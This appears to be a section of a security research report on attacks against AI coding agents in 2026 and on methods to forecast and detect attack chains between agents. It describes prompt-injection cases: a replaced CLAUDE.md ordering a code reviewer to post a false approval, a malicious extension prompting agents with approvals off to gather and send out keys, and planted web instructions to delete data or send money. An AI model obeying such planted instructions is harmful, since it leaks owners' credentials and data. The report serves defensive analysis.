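Attackers have tried to exploit AI agents, but few public reports confirm that anyone lost data or money because of a flaw in an agent. In the best-documented damaging attack of early 2026, the attacker used an AI agent as a tool and broke in through badly configured workflows. When the same attacker planted instructions for an AI code reviewer, the reviewer refused to follow them.

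People use the word "attack" for anything from a laboratory test to a theft, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades:

- In a demonstration, a researcher makes an attack work on a test system or their own account.
- An exposed installation is a real system that has the weakness and that an outsider could reach, with no sign that anyone has tried.
- In an attempted attack, somebody uses the technique against other people's systems, whether or not it works.
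- Confirmed harm means there is evidence that an attacker stole or damaged something, or took control of a real system.

Most cases in the earlier sections are demonstrations, including the theft of files from Claude Cowork and Kaplan's tests with Claude Code and Codex. They show that these attacks are possible, but not that criminals use them.

### Counting exposed installations

An OpenClaw installation is exposed if strangers can reach its gateway over the internet and get in. Researchers can estimate the number of gateways by sending a request to a large range of addresses and counting the replies that seem to come from OpenClaw. But a gateway that replies may still require a token, or may be a decoy set up to attract attackers. Addresses also change, so a count taken over several weeks can include the same installation twice.

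A total for OpenClaw therefore means little unless readers know which scanner produced it, when, and how it tested whether a stranger could get in. Novee's count of repositories that resembled the vulnerable ones has a similar weakness.

### OpenClaw skills that carried malware

OpenClaw treats the instructions in an installed skill as if the owner had written them. According to *ASTELD*, OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, did not require a code review for new skills in early 2026.

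At least one attacker used a malicious skill to deliver malware. Suwansathit and colleagues report that the skill contained a two-stage dropper, a kind of malware whose first part brings in the second. The attack worked through the instructions the model read and never passed through OpenClaw's command filter, so even a perfect filter would have missed it.

The security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it checked on ClawHub, or about 12%. The total rose to 1,184 as the investigation of this campaign, known as ClawHavoc, widened. The later total may come from a larger set of skills, so the malicious share may not have risen in proportion.

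Each malicious skill is an attempted attack. To measure the harm, investigators would need to know how many people installed one and how often the agent then followed its instructions.

### hackerbot-claw and the takeover of Trivy

In late February 2026, someone using the GitHub account hackerbot-claw began proposing changes to public software projects, including some belonging to Microsoft and Datadog. The proposals were meant to trigger automated workflows that would run the attacker's code. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory sent through an Open Source Security Foundation mailing list, Robinson (2026) rated the threat as high and warned that the campaign was stealing credentials.

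Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, reconstructed the attacks from workflow logs for StepSecurity, which sells protection for such workflows. GitHub lets a workflow run with a project's own credentials even when a stranger has proposed the change. Some of the targeted workflows also ran files from the proposal, which is dangerous because the stranger can alter those files. Others inserted the name of a branch or file into a command, so the attacker could hide shell commands in the name.

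Sharma says in one place that at least four of the seven targets ran the attacker's code, and in another that at least six did. The evidence also varies by target. Sharma infers that the attack on Microsoft's project succeeded because a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. Cohen (2026) treats that case as unconfirmed in *Hackerbot-Claw*, an analysis for the firm Pillar Security.

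The harm is much clearer at Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. One of Trivy's workflows loaded a setup step from proposed code, despite a comment in the workflow that it never executed such code. On 28 February, the attacker altered that step and stole a token with access across Aqua's organisation. The attacker used the token to change the project directly 19 minutes after the workflow started.

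The attacker also made the repository private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's extension for the editor VS Code. Aqua removed the workflow and restored public access. It said people who had installed Trivy through container images or package managers should not be affected.

At awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, the attacker stole a token that allowed changes to the project. The token would have expired after about an hour, and Cohen could not determine whether the attacker had used it.

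The harm in these cases is confirmed, but none of the attacks required a flaw in an AI agent. A person without AI could have exploited the same workflows. Cohen says that thousands of repositories still have such mistakes but does not explain how anyone counted them.

### How much of the campaign was automated?

The account's profile described it as an autonomous agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5. Datadog, one of the targets, reports the use of that model as the attacker's claim.

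Cohen found signs of heavy automation. In one case, only 11 seconds passed between copying a project and uploading the first change to it. But an ordinary script can also work that fast, so speed alone does not show that a language model was making decisions.

Other evidence points to a person. Someone started ten of the account's 69 profile workflow runs by hand, in sessions that would fit one person's working hours. Shortly after stealing the Trivy token, the attacker also set the profile to update less often, which would draw less attention.

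Cohen concludes that a human chose the targets and techniques, while a language model wrote the malicious code and handled the rapid attempts. This account fits the evidence better than Sharma's description of an autonomous bot, but it is an inference from timing and public records. Confirming who made each decision would require the operator's logs.

### The AI reviewer that refused

One target, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the project's CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads as trusted instructions, with instructions to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. Claude refused and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions that looked like ordinary project policy, and Claude refused those too.

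The workflow let any GitHub user start the reviewer and gave the reviewer permission to change the project, against the advice in Anthropic's documentation. Its log recorded a warning that it was bypassing the usual permission check, but the review continued.

Sharma credits a second layer of protection, an allowlist that limited Claude to reading proposals and commenting on them. The allowlist would have blocked the change to the front page even if Claude had obeyed, but not the false approval, because that was a comment. To prevent the false approval, the project depended on Claude's judgement, and two refusals are too few to show how reliable that judgement is.

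### An extension that used the developer's own agents

The malicious Trivy extension came closer to the attacks between agents described in the previous section. When a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents in the background, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with their approvals turned off. It gave each one a prompt, presented as a legal investigation, to collect passwords and keys and send them out.

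Cohen argues that agents running without approvals carry out such requests, but doesn't report testing this prompt. Claude had refused the attacker's instructions at ambient-code/platform, where they arrived in a project file. The extension's prompt would have looked like a request from the user. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude almost always obeyed instructions that looked like that.

A developer who downloaded the extension was compromised only if they also opened a project on a computer with one of the five agents installed and the model followed the attacker's instructions. In a second version, which may never have reached users, the attacker told the agent to put the stolen data in a new GitHub repository with a particular name. Cohen reports that nobody had found a public repository with that name by early March, but a search would not have turned up a private one.

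The extension is therefore an attempted attack on its users, although publishing it was part of the confirmed harm to Aqua. Its CVE entry, CVE-2026-28353, records a malicious release, not a bug in any of the five agents.

### Was LiteLLM part of the same campaign?

In 2026, attackers also put backdoors into releases of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to connect to language models from different companies. A link through Trivy is plausible because thousands of organisations run the scanner in their automated builds, and those builds may also hold the keys for publishing software.

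But Sharma and Cohen trace the credentials stolen from Aqua only as far as the VS Code extension. To establish a link, investigators would have to show that access gained in the first attack led to the key used to publish the LiteLLM releases. The use of the same scanner or similar malicious code would be weaker evidence.

Download counts would also be a poor measure of the damage to LiteLLM's users. An automated build may download the same release hundreds of times, and some copies may never run. But one infected build server could expose the keys to many projects. Counting compromises would require evidence from the affected computers, such as a connection to the attacker's server or later use of a stolen key.

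### Prompt injection on the open web

In spring 2026, three companies reported on instructions for AI systems that people had planted on public web pages. Google searched an archive of the web, and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* used Palo Alto Networks' own monitoring data. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described pages that the security firm Forcepoint had flagged.

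| Source | What it searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, with little social media | Mostly pranks, promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away; a small number aimed at data theft |
| Unit 42 | Pages seen by the company's monitoring | Twelve detailed cases; 28.6% of detected intents were to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data |
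| Sewani | Live pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection | Ten cases, including attempts to steal a key, delete files and send money |

None of the three studies reported a successful attack. The researchers examined web pages but not the agents that read them, so they were very unlikely to find one.

Google's search was the broadest. Google first looked for typical phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and finally had people check the results. Many of the early matches were articles explaining prompt injection. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no total, so the increase could be a small number of pages. Google also did not find many of the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

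Unit 42 rated each case by what its author intended. A planted instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent ever obeyed it. One page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, looks like the work of a determined scammer. It contained 24 planted prompts, all meant to persuade an AI system to approve an advertisement for fake "military glasses". Unit 42 knew of no case where this had worked against an advertising reviewer in real use.

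Some of Sewani's ten cases look more like jokes than attacks. One told the AI to write a poem about corn, and another was labelled "AI funnies". The attempt to steal a key mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may have been part of a puzzle. One page, which asked agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, also appears in Unit 42's collection, so adding the two sets of cases together would count it twice.

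Two campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler are better evidence of criminal intent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, one was a payment scam disguised as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them, which a prankster would have little reason to do.

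### Do few confirmed losses mean the risk is small?

A sceptic could argue that attackers have had plenty of time to exploit agents but have achieved little. Google found mostly simple attempts, and both prompt injections in the hackerbot-claw campaign failed. The reported flaws might matter less in practice than in demonstrations by firms that sell protection.

That argument is weaker because victims can't easily recognise these attacks. Suppose a company discovers that someone has misused one of its cloud keys. An agent may have leaked the key a month earlier after reading a planted instruction, but an employee could also have entered it on a fake login page. Unless the company kept the agent's prompts and tool calls, it may never find out which happened. At ambient-code/platform, the ordinary log hid Claude's reasoning, and investigators could follow it only because GitHub had saved it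 in a separate summary.

An agent can also steal data through services that the company uses every day. The second version of the Trivy extension would have sent stolen data to GitHub through the developer's own account, and this activity looks much like normal work. Even when a company understands what happened, it may prefer not to disclose it.

Attackers also have easier options. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, well-known workflow mistakes gave the attacker reliable control, while attempts to persuade Claude failed. Attackers who can exploit such mistakes have little reason to rely on a model that might refuse. This helps explain why losses have been few, even if agents are insecure.

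Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Datadog says current models are particularly good at exploiting well-documented vulnerabilities. If so, leaving a published flaw unpatched becomes more dangerous even if the flaw itself doesn't change.

There is no public evidence yet of widespread losses through agents. But nobody has measured how many losses go unreported, so we cannot conclude from the few confirmed ones that the risk is low.

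### Did attackers use flaws that were already known?

An attack is directly relevant to the buildup of flaws only if the attacker used a weakness that the people responsible knew about and had not removed. The table shows whether each weakness in agents meets this test.

| Incident | Evidence of harm through an agent | Known, unfixed weakness in an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | Attempted attack | Possibly: OpenClaw trusted skills by design, but it is unclear who had warned its developers beforehand |
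| Takeover of Trivy | None; the harm came through a workflow | No |
| Malicious Trivy extension | Attempted attack | No specific flaw; it used modes that skip approvals by design |
| Instructions for Claude at ambient-code/platform | Attempted attack, which failed | Yes: prompt injection, made more dangerous by settings that Anthropic advised against |
| Instructions on public web pages | Attempted attacks | Yes: prompt injection in general |

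The two clear matches both involve prompt injection, which vendors can reduce but not eliminate, and neither led to confirmed harm. The confirmed harm to Trivy came from a familiar type of mistake, but that mistake was in the project's workflow, so it isn't evidence of how vendors maintain their agents.

None of these attackers is known to have exploited an incomplete fix or a flaw copied from another agent. An attack using Plugin4Shell on GitHub Copilot would be a direct example, but none was publicly known by late September.

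## How well can cross-agent attack chains be forecast?

If researchers know what the agents share, they can often work out which attack chains are possible between them. They can estimate how often a chain succeeds only for the models and attacks they have tested, and they have little basis for predicting when someone will use it.

Each of these forecasts needs different evidence. One working demonstration proves that a chain is possible, as Kaplan's tests did for Claude Code and Codex, but no number of failed attempts can rule it out. To estimate a success rate, researchers have to repeat the attack many times under stated conditions. To predict when attackers will use it, researchers would also have to know what the attackers want and whether there is an easier way in. The hackerbot-claw attacker, for example, gained far more from badly configured workflows than from planted instructions.

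### ATAG: deriving chains from facts and rules

An attack graph is a diagram or logical model of the attack steps a system permits and the conditions each step needs. Security teams use these graphs for company networks, and MulVAL, an open-source program first described in 2005, can generate them. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to applications made up of several agents.

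An analyst first enters facts about the application's layout: which agent takes the user's request, which delivers the result, which pass material to each other directly or through shared memory, and which contact the outside world. The analyst also enters the language model behind each agent, the attacks that work on that model, and any missing safeguard, such as a filter on incoming text. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent of the CVE catalogue for language models, so they started their own database. Its 44 records covered 37 model versions and came from three papers and the team's own tests.

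ATAG then applies rules. Each rule says that if certain facts are true, the attacker gains a new ability, and that ability can serve as a condition in another rule. The team's trip-planning application shows how this works. One agent picks a city, another researches it on the web, and a third writes the itinerary. Three rules produce the chain:

1. If the agent that takes requests has no input filter and its model accepts planted links, an attacker can inject instructions into it.
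2. If that agent feeds one that browses the web, and the browsing agent's model obeys hostile web content, the attacker can make the browsing agent exceed its task.
3. If the browsing agent feeds the one that writes the answer, and that agent's model accepts the planted content, the attacker can put false information in the answer.

The graph shows every fact, rule and new ability, so an analyst can see which change would break the chain. In the team's matching attack, someone had inserted a recommendation for a malicious website into the trip request. The browsing agent picked up hidden text on that site, and the finished itinerary sent the traveller to a place the attacker had chosen.

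The other test application answered email. An orchestrator gave work to agents that fetched, sorted and ranked messages and drafted replies. The attacker sent one email that made the sorting agent reveal its internal instructions, then another that made the drafting agent search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts. ATAG's graph contained both leaks.

These results are weak evidence that ATAG can forecast attack chains, because the team wrote its rules for the same two attacks. One rule, for example, applies only to an agent that fetches mail from a server. The evidence would be stronger if the finished rules, applied to a third application, produced a chain nobody had thought of and that chain worked.

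The email graph also starts in a different place from the attack. Every chain in it requires the orchestrator to be open to prompt injection, but the attacker's text arrived in the fetched mail. If the developers filtered the user's requests to the orchestrator and recorded the filter, the graph would no longer show the chain, even though the attacker could still send the same emails.

### What a missing entry hides

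ATAG cannot find an attack chain that runs through a connection the analyst did not enter. If two agents read the same settings folder and the analyst overlooks it, the graph shows no path between them, just as if they shared nothing. Customers of Google's Dialogflow could not have entered the environment their chatbots shared, because Google did not let them inspect it.

Flaws missing from the database have the same effect. A newly released model with no records could look safer than an older, closely studied one. ATAG also ties its vulnerability facts to the language model, so a flaw in the harness, such as an unprotected settings file, would need new kinds of facts and rules. An empty graph therefore means only that the facts and rules entered so far produce no chain.

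ATAG ranks the chains it finds using published attack success rates. It multiplies the scores of the conditions that a step needs, and keeps the highest score when several routes lead to the same ability. The two case studies tested whether the graphs contained the attacks, but not whether the scores matched how often the attacks succeeded. A simple example shows how easily such scores can mislead.

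### One exposure and fifty

The numbers in this example are invented. Each time agent A reads text planted by an attacker, the text has a 0.1 probability of hijacking it. If it does, there is a 0.5 probability that agent B loads the file A has altered. If B loads the file, there is a 0.8 probability that it reaches stored credentials. The chance that one exposure leads to stolen credentials is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%.

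The probability of each later step has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had succeeded. If B usually loads A's files but tends to reject altered ones, its ordinary loading rate would overstate the chance that it loads an altered file.

Suppose A reads planted text fifty times. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 87%. If they are fully correlated, either all fifty attempts succeed or all fail, and the chance is still 4%. The expected number of successful attempts is two in both cases, but a company that wants to avoid even one theft faces a much higher risk when the outcomes are independent.

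Real cases will usually fall in between, because the same model and settings handle every attempt. For example, the 0.5 might mean that the company doesn't know which of two versions of B it has, one that always loads the file or one that never does. The chance of a theft over fifty exposures is then about 49%. The company could replace that figure with either 98% or zero by checking the version.

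Next, B's vendor releases a patch that cuts the chance that B loads the altered file from 0.5 to 0.05. Later, the company installs a new agent, C, which treats A's files just as B did before the patch.

| Invented case | One exposure | Fifty independent exposures | Fifty fully correlated exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and unpatched B | 4% | 87% | 4% |
| A and patched B | 0.4% | 18% | 0.4% |
| A, patched B and new C | 4.24% | 89% | 4.24% |

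In the last row, a hijacked A causes a theft unless the attack fails through both B and C, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.576. One exposure therefore leads to a theft with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.576) = 0.0424. The patch to B works as intended, but the company is slightly worse off than before the patch because it has added another product with the old flaw.

ATAG keeps only the highest-scoring route, so it would give 4% here, which is close to the correct figure. If B and C were both unpatched, it would still give 4%, but the correct figure would be 6.4%.

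### TOMA: computing how hostile text spreads

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how strongly an attack on one agent affects the others. Their paper, *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, describes TOMA, a test attack that enters through an agent that reads outside material and is meant to reach one that can run commands or change files. TOMA includes a mathematical model of how contamination spreads.

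The model gives each agent *i* a contamination value *T<sub>i</sub>* between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). At each time step, it takes the average value of the agents that feed agent *i* and raises it to a power *p*, which is usually above 1 so that weak contamination fades. The result, *I<sub>i</sub>*, is the incoming influence. The new value is

*T<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = *T<sub>i</sub>*(*t* − 1) + (1 − *T<sub>i</sub>*(*t* − 1)) × *I<sub>i</sub>*(*t*).

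Suppose *p* is 1.4 and a clean agent receives material from two others, one fully contaminated and one clean. The average is 0.5, and 0.5<sup>1.4</sup> is about 0.379, so the agent's value rises from 0 to 0.379. If the other two stay the same, the agent's value rises to 0.614 at the next step. The value can never fall, so the formula cannot represent an agent that recognises hostile text and discards it.

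To check the model, the team had a compromised agent broadcast hostile instructions in Magentic-One, a framework for running groups of agents, with GPT-4o as the language model. They measured how closely each agent's output resembled the original instruction. Across five arrangements of agents, the model predicted fairly well which agents would be more affected, though its values were somewhat too high. The team compared the results with predictions for several values of *p*, which is a looser test than fixing one value beforehand. A value of 0.6 for an agent also doesn't mean a 60% chance that it will do harm, because an agent can repeat an instruction without obeying it.

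The full attack succeeded in 40% to 78% of runs, depending mostly on the model, but also on the framework, arrangement and goal. Groups with a central agent that passed messages to the rest were generally easier to compromise than chains, where each extra agent could reword or reject the instruction. The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

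Liang and colleagues also compared their model with a simple baseline that always sends the attack by the shortest route. Where agents formed a tree, chain or ring, the baseline did about as well, because there was often only one route. The model helped when there were several routes. In one densely connected group, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the model's route and 32% with the shortest. The contamination model is therefore useful for choosing routes, even if its values cannot serve as success rates.

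TOMA also succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios on two existing applications, the research assistant GPT-Researcher and the financial system TradingAgents. The researchers report this as an 85% success rate, with up to ten rounds of revision allowed in each scenario and success after four tries on average. An attack with a 17% chance of success on each independent try would match both figures, succeeding within ten tries about 85% of the time and after four tries on average. TOMA's tries were not independent, since each built on the last, but the comparison shows that its chance of success on one try may be far below 85%.

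In two of the three failures, the hostile text ended up only in saved reports, which no agent in the application read again. In the third, the input was mostly numbers and left little room for instructions. A forecast that covers only one application would show the attack ending at the saved reports, but it might continue if the user later opened them with another vendor's agent.

### SAIGuard: simulating a message before delivery

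Instead of estimating the risk to a whole system in advance, an operator could forecast what one message will do just before an agent receives it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, built a filter that works in four steps:

1. It turns each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into a list of numbers, and adds the new message to the recipient's list.
2. A neural network passes these numbers along the connections between agents to approximate several rounds of conversation. The real agents do not run.
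3. Another network, trained on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the result. It makes larger errors when the result is unlike what it saw in training.
4. If the error is too large for any agent or for the whole group, SAIGuard stops the message. It blocks a hostile message from outside, and if someone has altered a message between two agents, it asks the sender to write it again.

The researchers simulate the whole group because of a small experiment with six agents. An attack through one agent's tool changed no individual agent's state by more than 3%, but changed the group's combined state by about 52%. A monitor checking agents one at a time could easily have missed the attack.

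The paper compared SAIGuard with six defences that look for harmful agents after those agents have produced output. XG-Guard was the best of the six on average. The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded, averaged over four arrangements of agents.

| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.26% | 9.06% | 8.49% |
| Attack through a tool | 54.06% | 17.51% | 9.62% |
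| Poisoned memory | 51.16% | 38.99% | 3.36% |
| Altered messages between agents | 13.99% | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| **Average** | **34.62%** | **16.51%** | **5.37%** |

About four fifths of SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard came from defending against poisoned memory, and the two were nearly equal against prompt injection. The agents also completed more of their tasks correctly with SAIGuard, partly because it removes messages rather than agents. The main tests used eight agents. Attacks also succeeded less often with SAIGuard than with XG-Guard in further tests with 20, 50 and 80 agents.

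The simulation accounts for a modest part of this. When Shi and colleagues removed it in a test with poisoned memory, SAIGuard still caught 96.7% of the hostile messages, compared with 99.0% for the full version. Cutting the misses by about two thirds is worthwhile, but SAIGuard could detect most of the hostile messages without forecasting how they would spread.

SAIGuard handles only text, so it could miss instructions hidden in an image. It learns what is normal from past conversations, so a company may have to retrain it after giving its agents a new kind of work. Above all, it must be placed between the agents to stop messages. When Copilot changes Claude Code's settings file, the agents exchange no messages, and the two vendors have no shared filter.

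### CASPIAN: detecting a cascade under way

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts working after hostile text has entered the system. The paper defines a cascade as harmful influence that spreads between agents and reinforces itself. After every turn, the program estimates how strongly each agent influences each of the others through messages, memory, tools and task execution. One agent counts as influencing another if its actions help predict what the other does next, beyond what the other's own history would predict.

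CASPIAN puts these estimates in a matrix, with a row and a column for each agent, and calculates two numbers from it. The larger, *λ*<sub>1</sub>, measures the strongest overall pattern of influence, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> measures the next strongest. In a busy but healthy group, *λ*<sub>1</sub> may grow while staying well ahead of *λ*<sub>2</sub>. CASPIAN issues a provisional alert when *λ*<sub>1</sub> and the sum of the two both grow while *λ*<sub>2</sub> catches up with *λ*<sub>1</sub>, a sign that separate patterns of influence are merging.

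It confirms the alert immediately if a strong enough route connects the agents and the pattern either changes abruptly or involves several channels. Otherwise it waits to see whether the warning signs last. This is closer to detection than forecasting, since it predicts only that a spread already in progress will continue.

The team ran 727 scenarios on each of four frameworks, for 2,908 recorded runs. With the alarm set to go off in 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 79.0% of attacks overall and 74.3% within five turns of the hostile text entering. On the AutoGen framework it detected 86.8%, compared with 64.5% for BlindGuard, the best competing method that analyses connections between agents, and 71.3% for a language model that read the complete record afterwards.

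The results for another framework, LLM Debate, are harder to interpret. In the results broken down by attack type, CASPIAN caught between 71.8% and 76.1% of attacks there, but in the comparison with rivals, the figure is 84.2%.

A 5% false alarm rate could also be a heavy burden. If a company ran 10,000 jobs a day and attackers reached ten of them, CASPIAN would catch about eight attacks and raise roughly 500 false alarms. Five turns may be too long to wait, because an agent can send out a password in one turn.

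CASPIAN needs detailed records from all four channels. With messages alone, it caught only 61.2% of attacks, so it would probably do worse across products whose vendors don't share their logs. Venkatesh and colleagues have not yet tested it against attackers who know how it works and try to evade it.

The researchers found that, before the hostile text entered, influence patterns were nearly the same in runs where the attack later succeeded as in runs where it failed. This suggests that measurements of normal activity do not reveal which attack will work. Facts about the system's design may still help narrow it down, because in the TOMA experiments the choice of model and the arrangement of agents, both fixed before the attack, strongly affected the success rate. For the same reason, the researchers go too far in suggesting that vulnerability emerges during the interaction rather than from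 fixed properties of the system.

SAIGuard is also compared with BlindGuard, but the SAIGuard and CASPIAN papers use different attacks and measures. SAIGuard's score is based on attacks that still succeed, while CASPIAN's is based on attacks it detects. Neither result shows which product would protect a given company better.

### Agent Hacks Agents: searching for new weaknesses

Forecasting an attack chain depends on knowing the weaknesses of each agent in it, and those weaknesses can change within days as new versions come out. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of AI agents to search for weaknesses in another. Before each attack, the searching agents must write down why they expect it to work, what condition it depends on and what result would prove their explanation wrong. They then run the attack in a sandbox and compare the outcome with what they wrote.

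One such explanation was that an agent accepts a claim of ownership without proof. The explanation would be wrong if the agent checked who the owner was. In one series of tests, eight results supported it and none contradicted it.

The system keeps an explanation only after at least three supporting results, including a successful attack. It also requires that

(supporting results + 1) / (conclusive results + 2) ≥ 0.6.

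Three supporting results out of three give 4/5 = 0.8, which passes, while three out of six give 4/8 = 0.5, which fails. By the end, the system had kept 117 explanations in eight families, such as false claims of authority and harmful tasks split into steps that look harmless.

Mao and colleagues then froze the explanations and tested them on cases the search had not used, with one attempt per case. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. Results varied widely across the three sets of test cases. The success rate was about 76% on AgentHazard, where the attacker gives the agent instructions directly, and about 23% on AgentDyn, where the attacker can only plant text in material the agent reads. On the third set, DTap, attacks its makers had already published did slightly better than the new ones.

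A realistic value for the 0.1 in the invented example would therefore have to come from the test that most resembles the expected attack. For prompt injection, AgentDyn is closer than AgentHazard. Even then, the figure would not apply to Claude Code or Codex as most people use them, because the team ran both harnesses with models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek rather than Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models.

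The comparison with other methods was also somewhat uneven, because the search used stronger models than they did. In a partial rerun that used the same model for most of the methods, the new system tied for first on AgentHazard, led clearly on AgentDyn and led by about one percentage point on DTap.

The experiments also show why forecasters should test on new cases. The full system includes a critic that regularly reviews the explanations. In one setting, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but it lowered the success rate on new cases by almost 18 percentage points.

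Many weaknesses carried over to other products. On AgentHazard, explanations found with one model were on average 88% as effective on the other models as those models' own explanations. But explanations from DTap succeeded in only 7.7% of cases on AgentDyn. Combining two related weaknesses in one attack raised the success rate by 4 to 6 points on two sets of cases and lowered it by 7 points on the third, so two flaws that seem likely to work together may not, even inside a single agent.

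Patches based on the explanations cut the attack success rate on AgentHazard by 41 points, but it was still about 35%. The researchers tested only single agents and left groups of agents to future work. Their method could give ATAG up-to-date information about each agent's weaknesses, but someone would still have to measure how often agent B trusts a file that agent A has altered.

### Three OpenClaw components with no advisories

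It is rare to be able to compare an earlier list of possible weak points with what researchers found later. OpenClaw offers one such case. Suwansathit and colleagues divided the product into ten components, and three of them had no advisories in February 2026. The three had a few by mid-April:

| Component | February | Mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| The user's operating system | 0 | 3 |
| The connection to the language model's provider | 0 | 2 |
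| Communication between OpenClaw agents | 0 | 1 |

According to Suwansathit and colleagues, all three were already on their list in February, and the later advisories confirm "that the taxonomy's scope was correct". The result is some evidence that the list is useful, since it would have looked less useful if all three still had no advisories while hundreds appeared elsewhere.

But the forecast was hard to prove wrong. The researchers gave no probability or deadline, and named no component they expected to stay free of flaws. They also attribute the low April counts to these components being new rather than to a lack of risk, so zero advisories would probably not have changed their minds.

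Someone who knew nothing about OpenClaw's design could have done just as well by predicting that almost every component would get an advisory if enough people kept looking. OpenClaw gained 280 advisories between the two counts. If each had only a 1% chance of concerning a particular component, the chance of at least one advisory for that component would be 1 − 0.99<sup>280</sup>, or about 94%.

The six advisories are also only about 2% of the 280 that OpenClaw gained, and the list did not predict that the gateway and the messaging adapters would gain the most. It also wasn't a forecast of attack chains. Only one of the six advisories concerns communication between agents, and an advisory about a component doesn't show that an attacker could use it to get from one agent to another. The chain that Suwansathit and colleagues pieced together from separate OpenClaw fixes is no better a test of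 forecasting, because they worked it out after the developers had made the fixes.

### A test that a forecast could fail

A proper test would start before a release and give the forecasters a real chance of being wrong. It could work like this:

1. Shortly before a new version comes out, the forecasters list specific chains. Each entry names the agent where the attack starts, what it changes, the agent that trusts the change and the resulting harm. The list also includes chains they consider unlikely.
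2. They give each chain a probability that a skilled team will make it work within, say, 40 hours, and an expected success rate over 100 attempts with a named model and default settings. Separately, they estimate the probability that investigators will confirm a real attack by a certain date.
3. They leave the list with an independent body that records the date and keeps it sealed, so that it neither helps attackers nor prompts the vendor to change the release.
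4. Testers who have not seen the probabilities spend equal time on every chain. They also look for chains that are not on the list.
5. The independent body opens the forecasts and scores them alongside those of a simple rival.

Comparing a forecast with a simple baseline matters because the forecast can be fairly accurate and still add nothing to what the baseline predicts. One baseline would give every chain the success rate from the previous release. Another would predict that an attack will work whenever one agent can write to a file that another loads.

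The Brier score is a common way to compare such forecasts. It is the average, over all chains, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the chain worked and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

In a hypothetical test of ten chains, three work. One forecaster gives every chain a 30% chance of working and scores 0.21. A second forecaster gives 80% to four chains, including the three that work, and 10% to the other six. The second forecaster scores (3 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.082, which is much better even though one confident prediction was wrong.

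Ten chains would be too few to make that result reliable, especially if several depend on the same flaw. If five chains pass through one unprotected settings folder, they may succeed or fail together and provide little more evidence than a single chain. The test would need many products and releases, and the scorers should report how many separate flaws the chains involve.

Chains that testers find outside the list need a separate count, because the Brier score covers only the listed ones. A method like ATAG could score perfectly on every chain it lists and still miss one that runs through a connection nobody entered as input.

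Forecasts of real attacks would be the hardest to score. Confirmed cases are rare, and victims may not notice or report an attack, so a forecaster who gave every chain a probability near zero would probably score well for years. The vendor may also patch a chain before anyone uses it. A sensible test would report these results separately, along with the date of any patch and how thoroughly investigators had looked for attacks.
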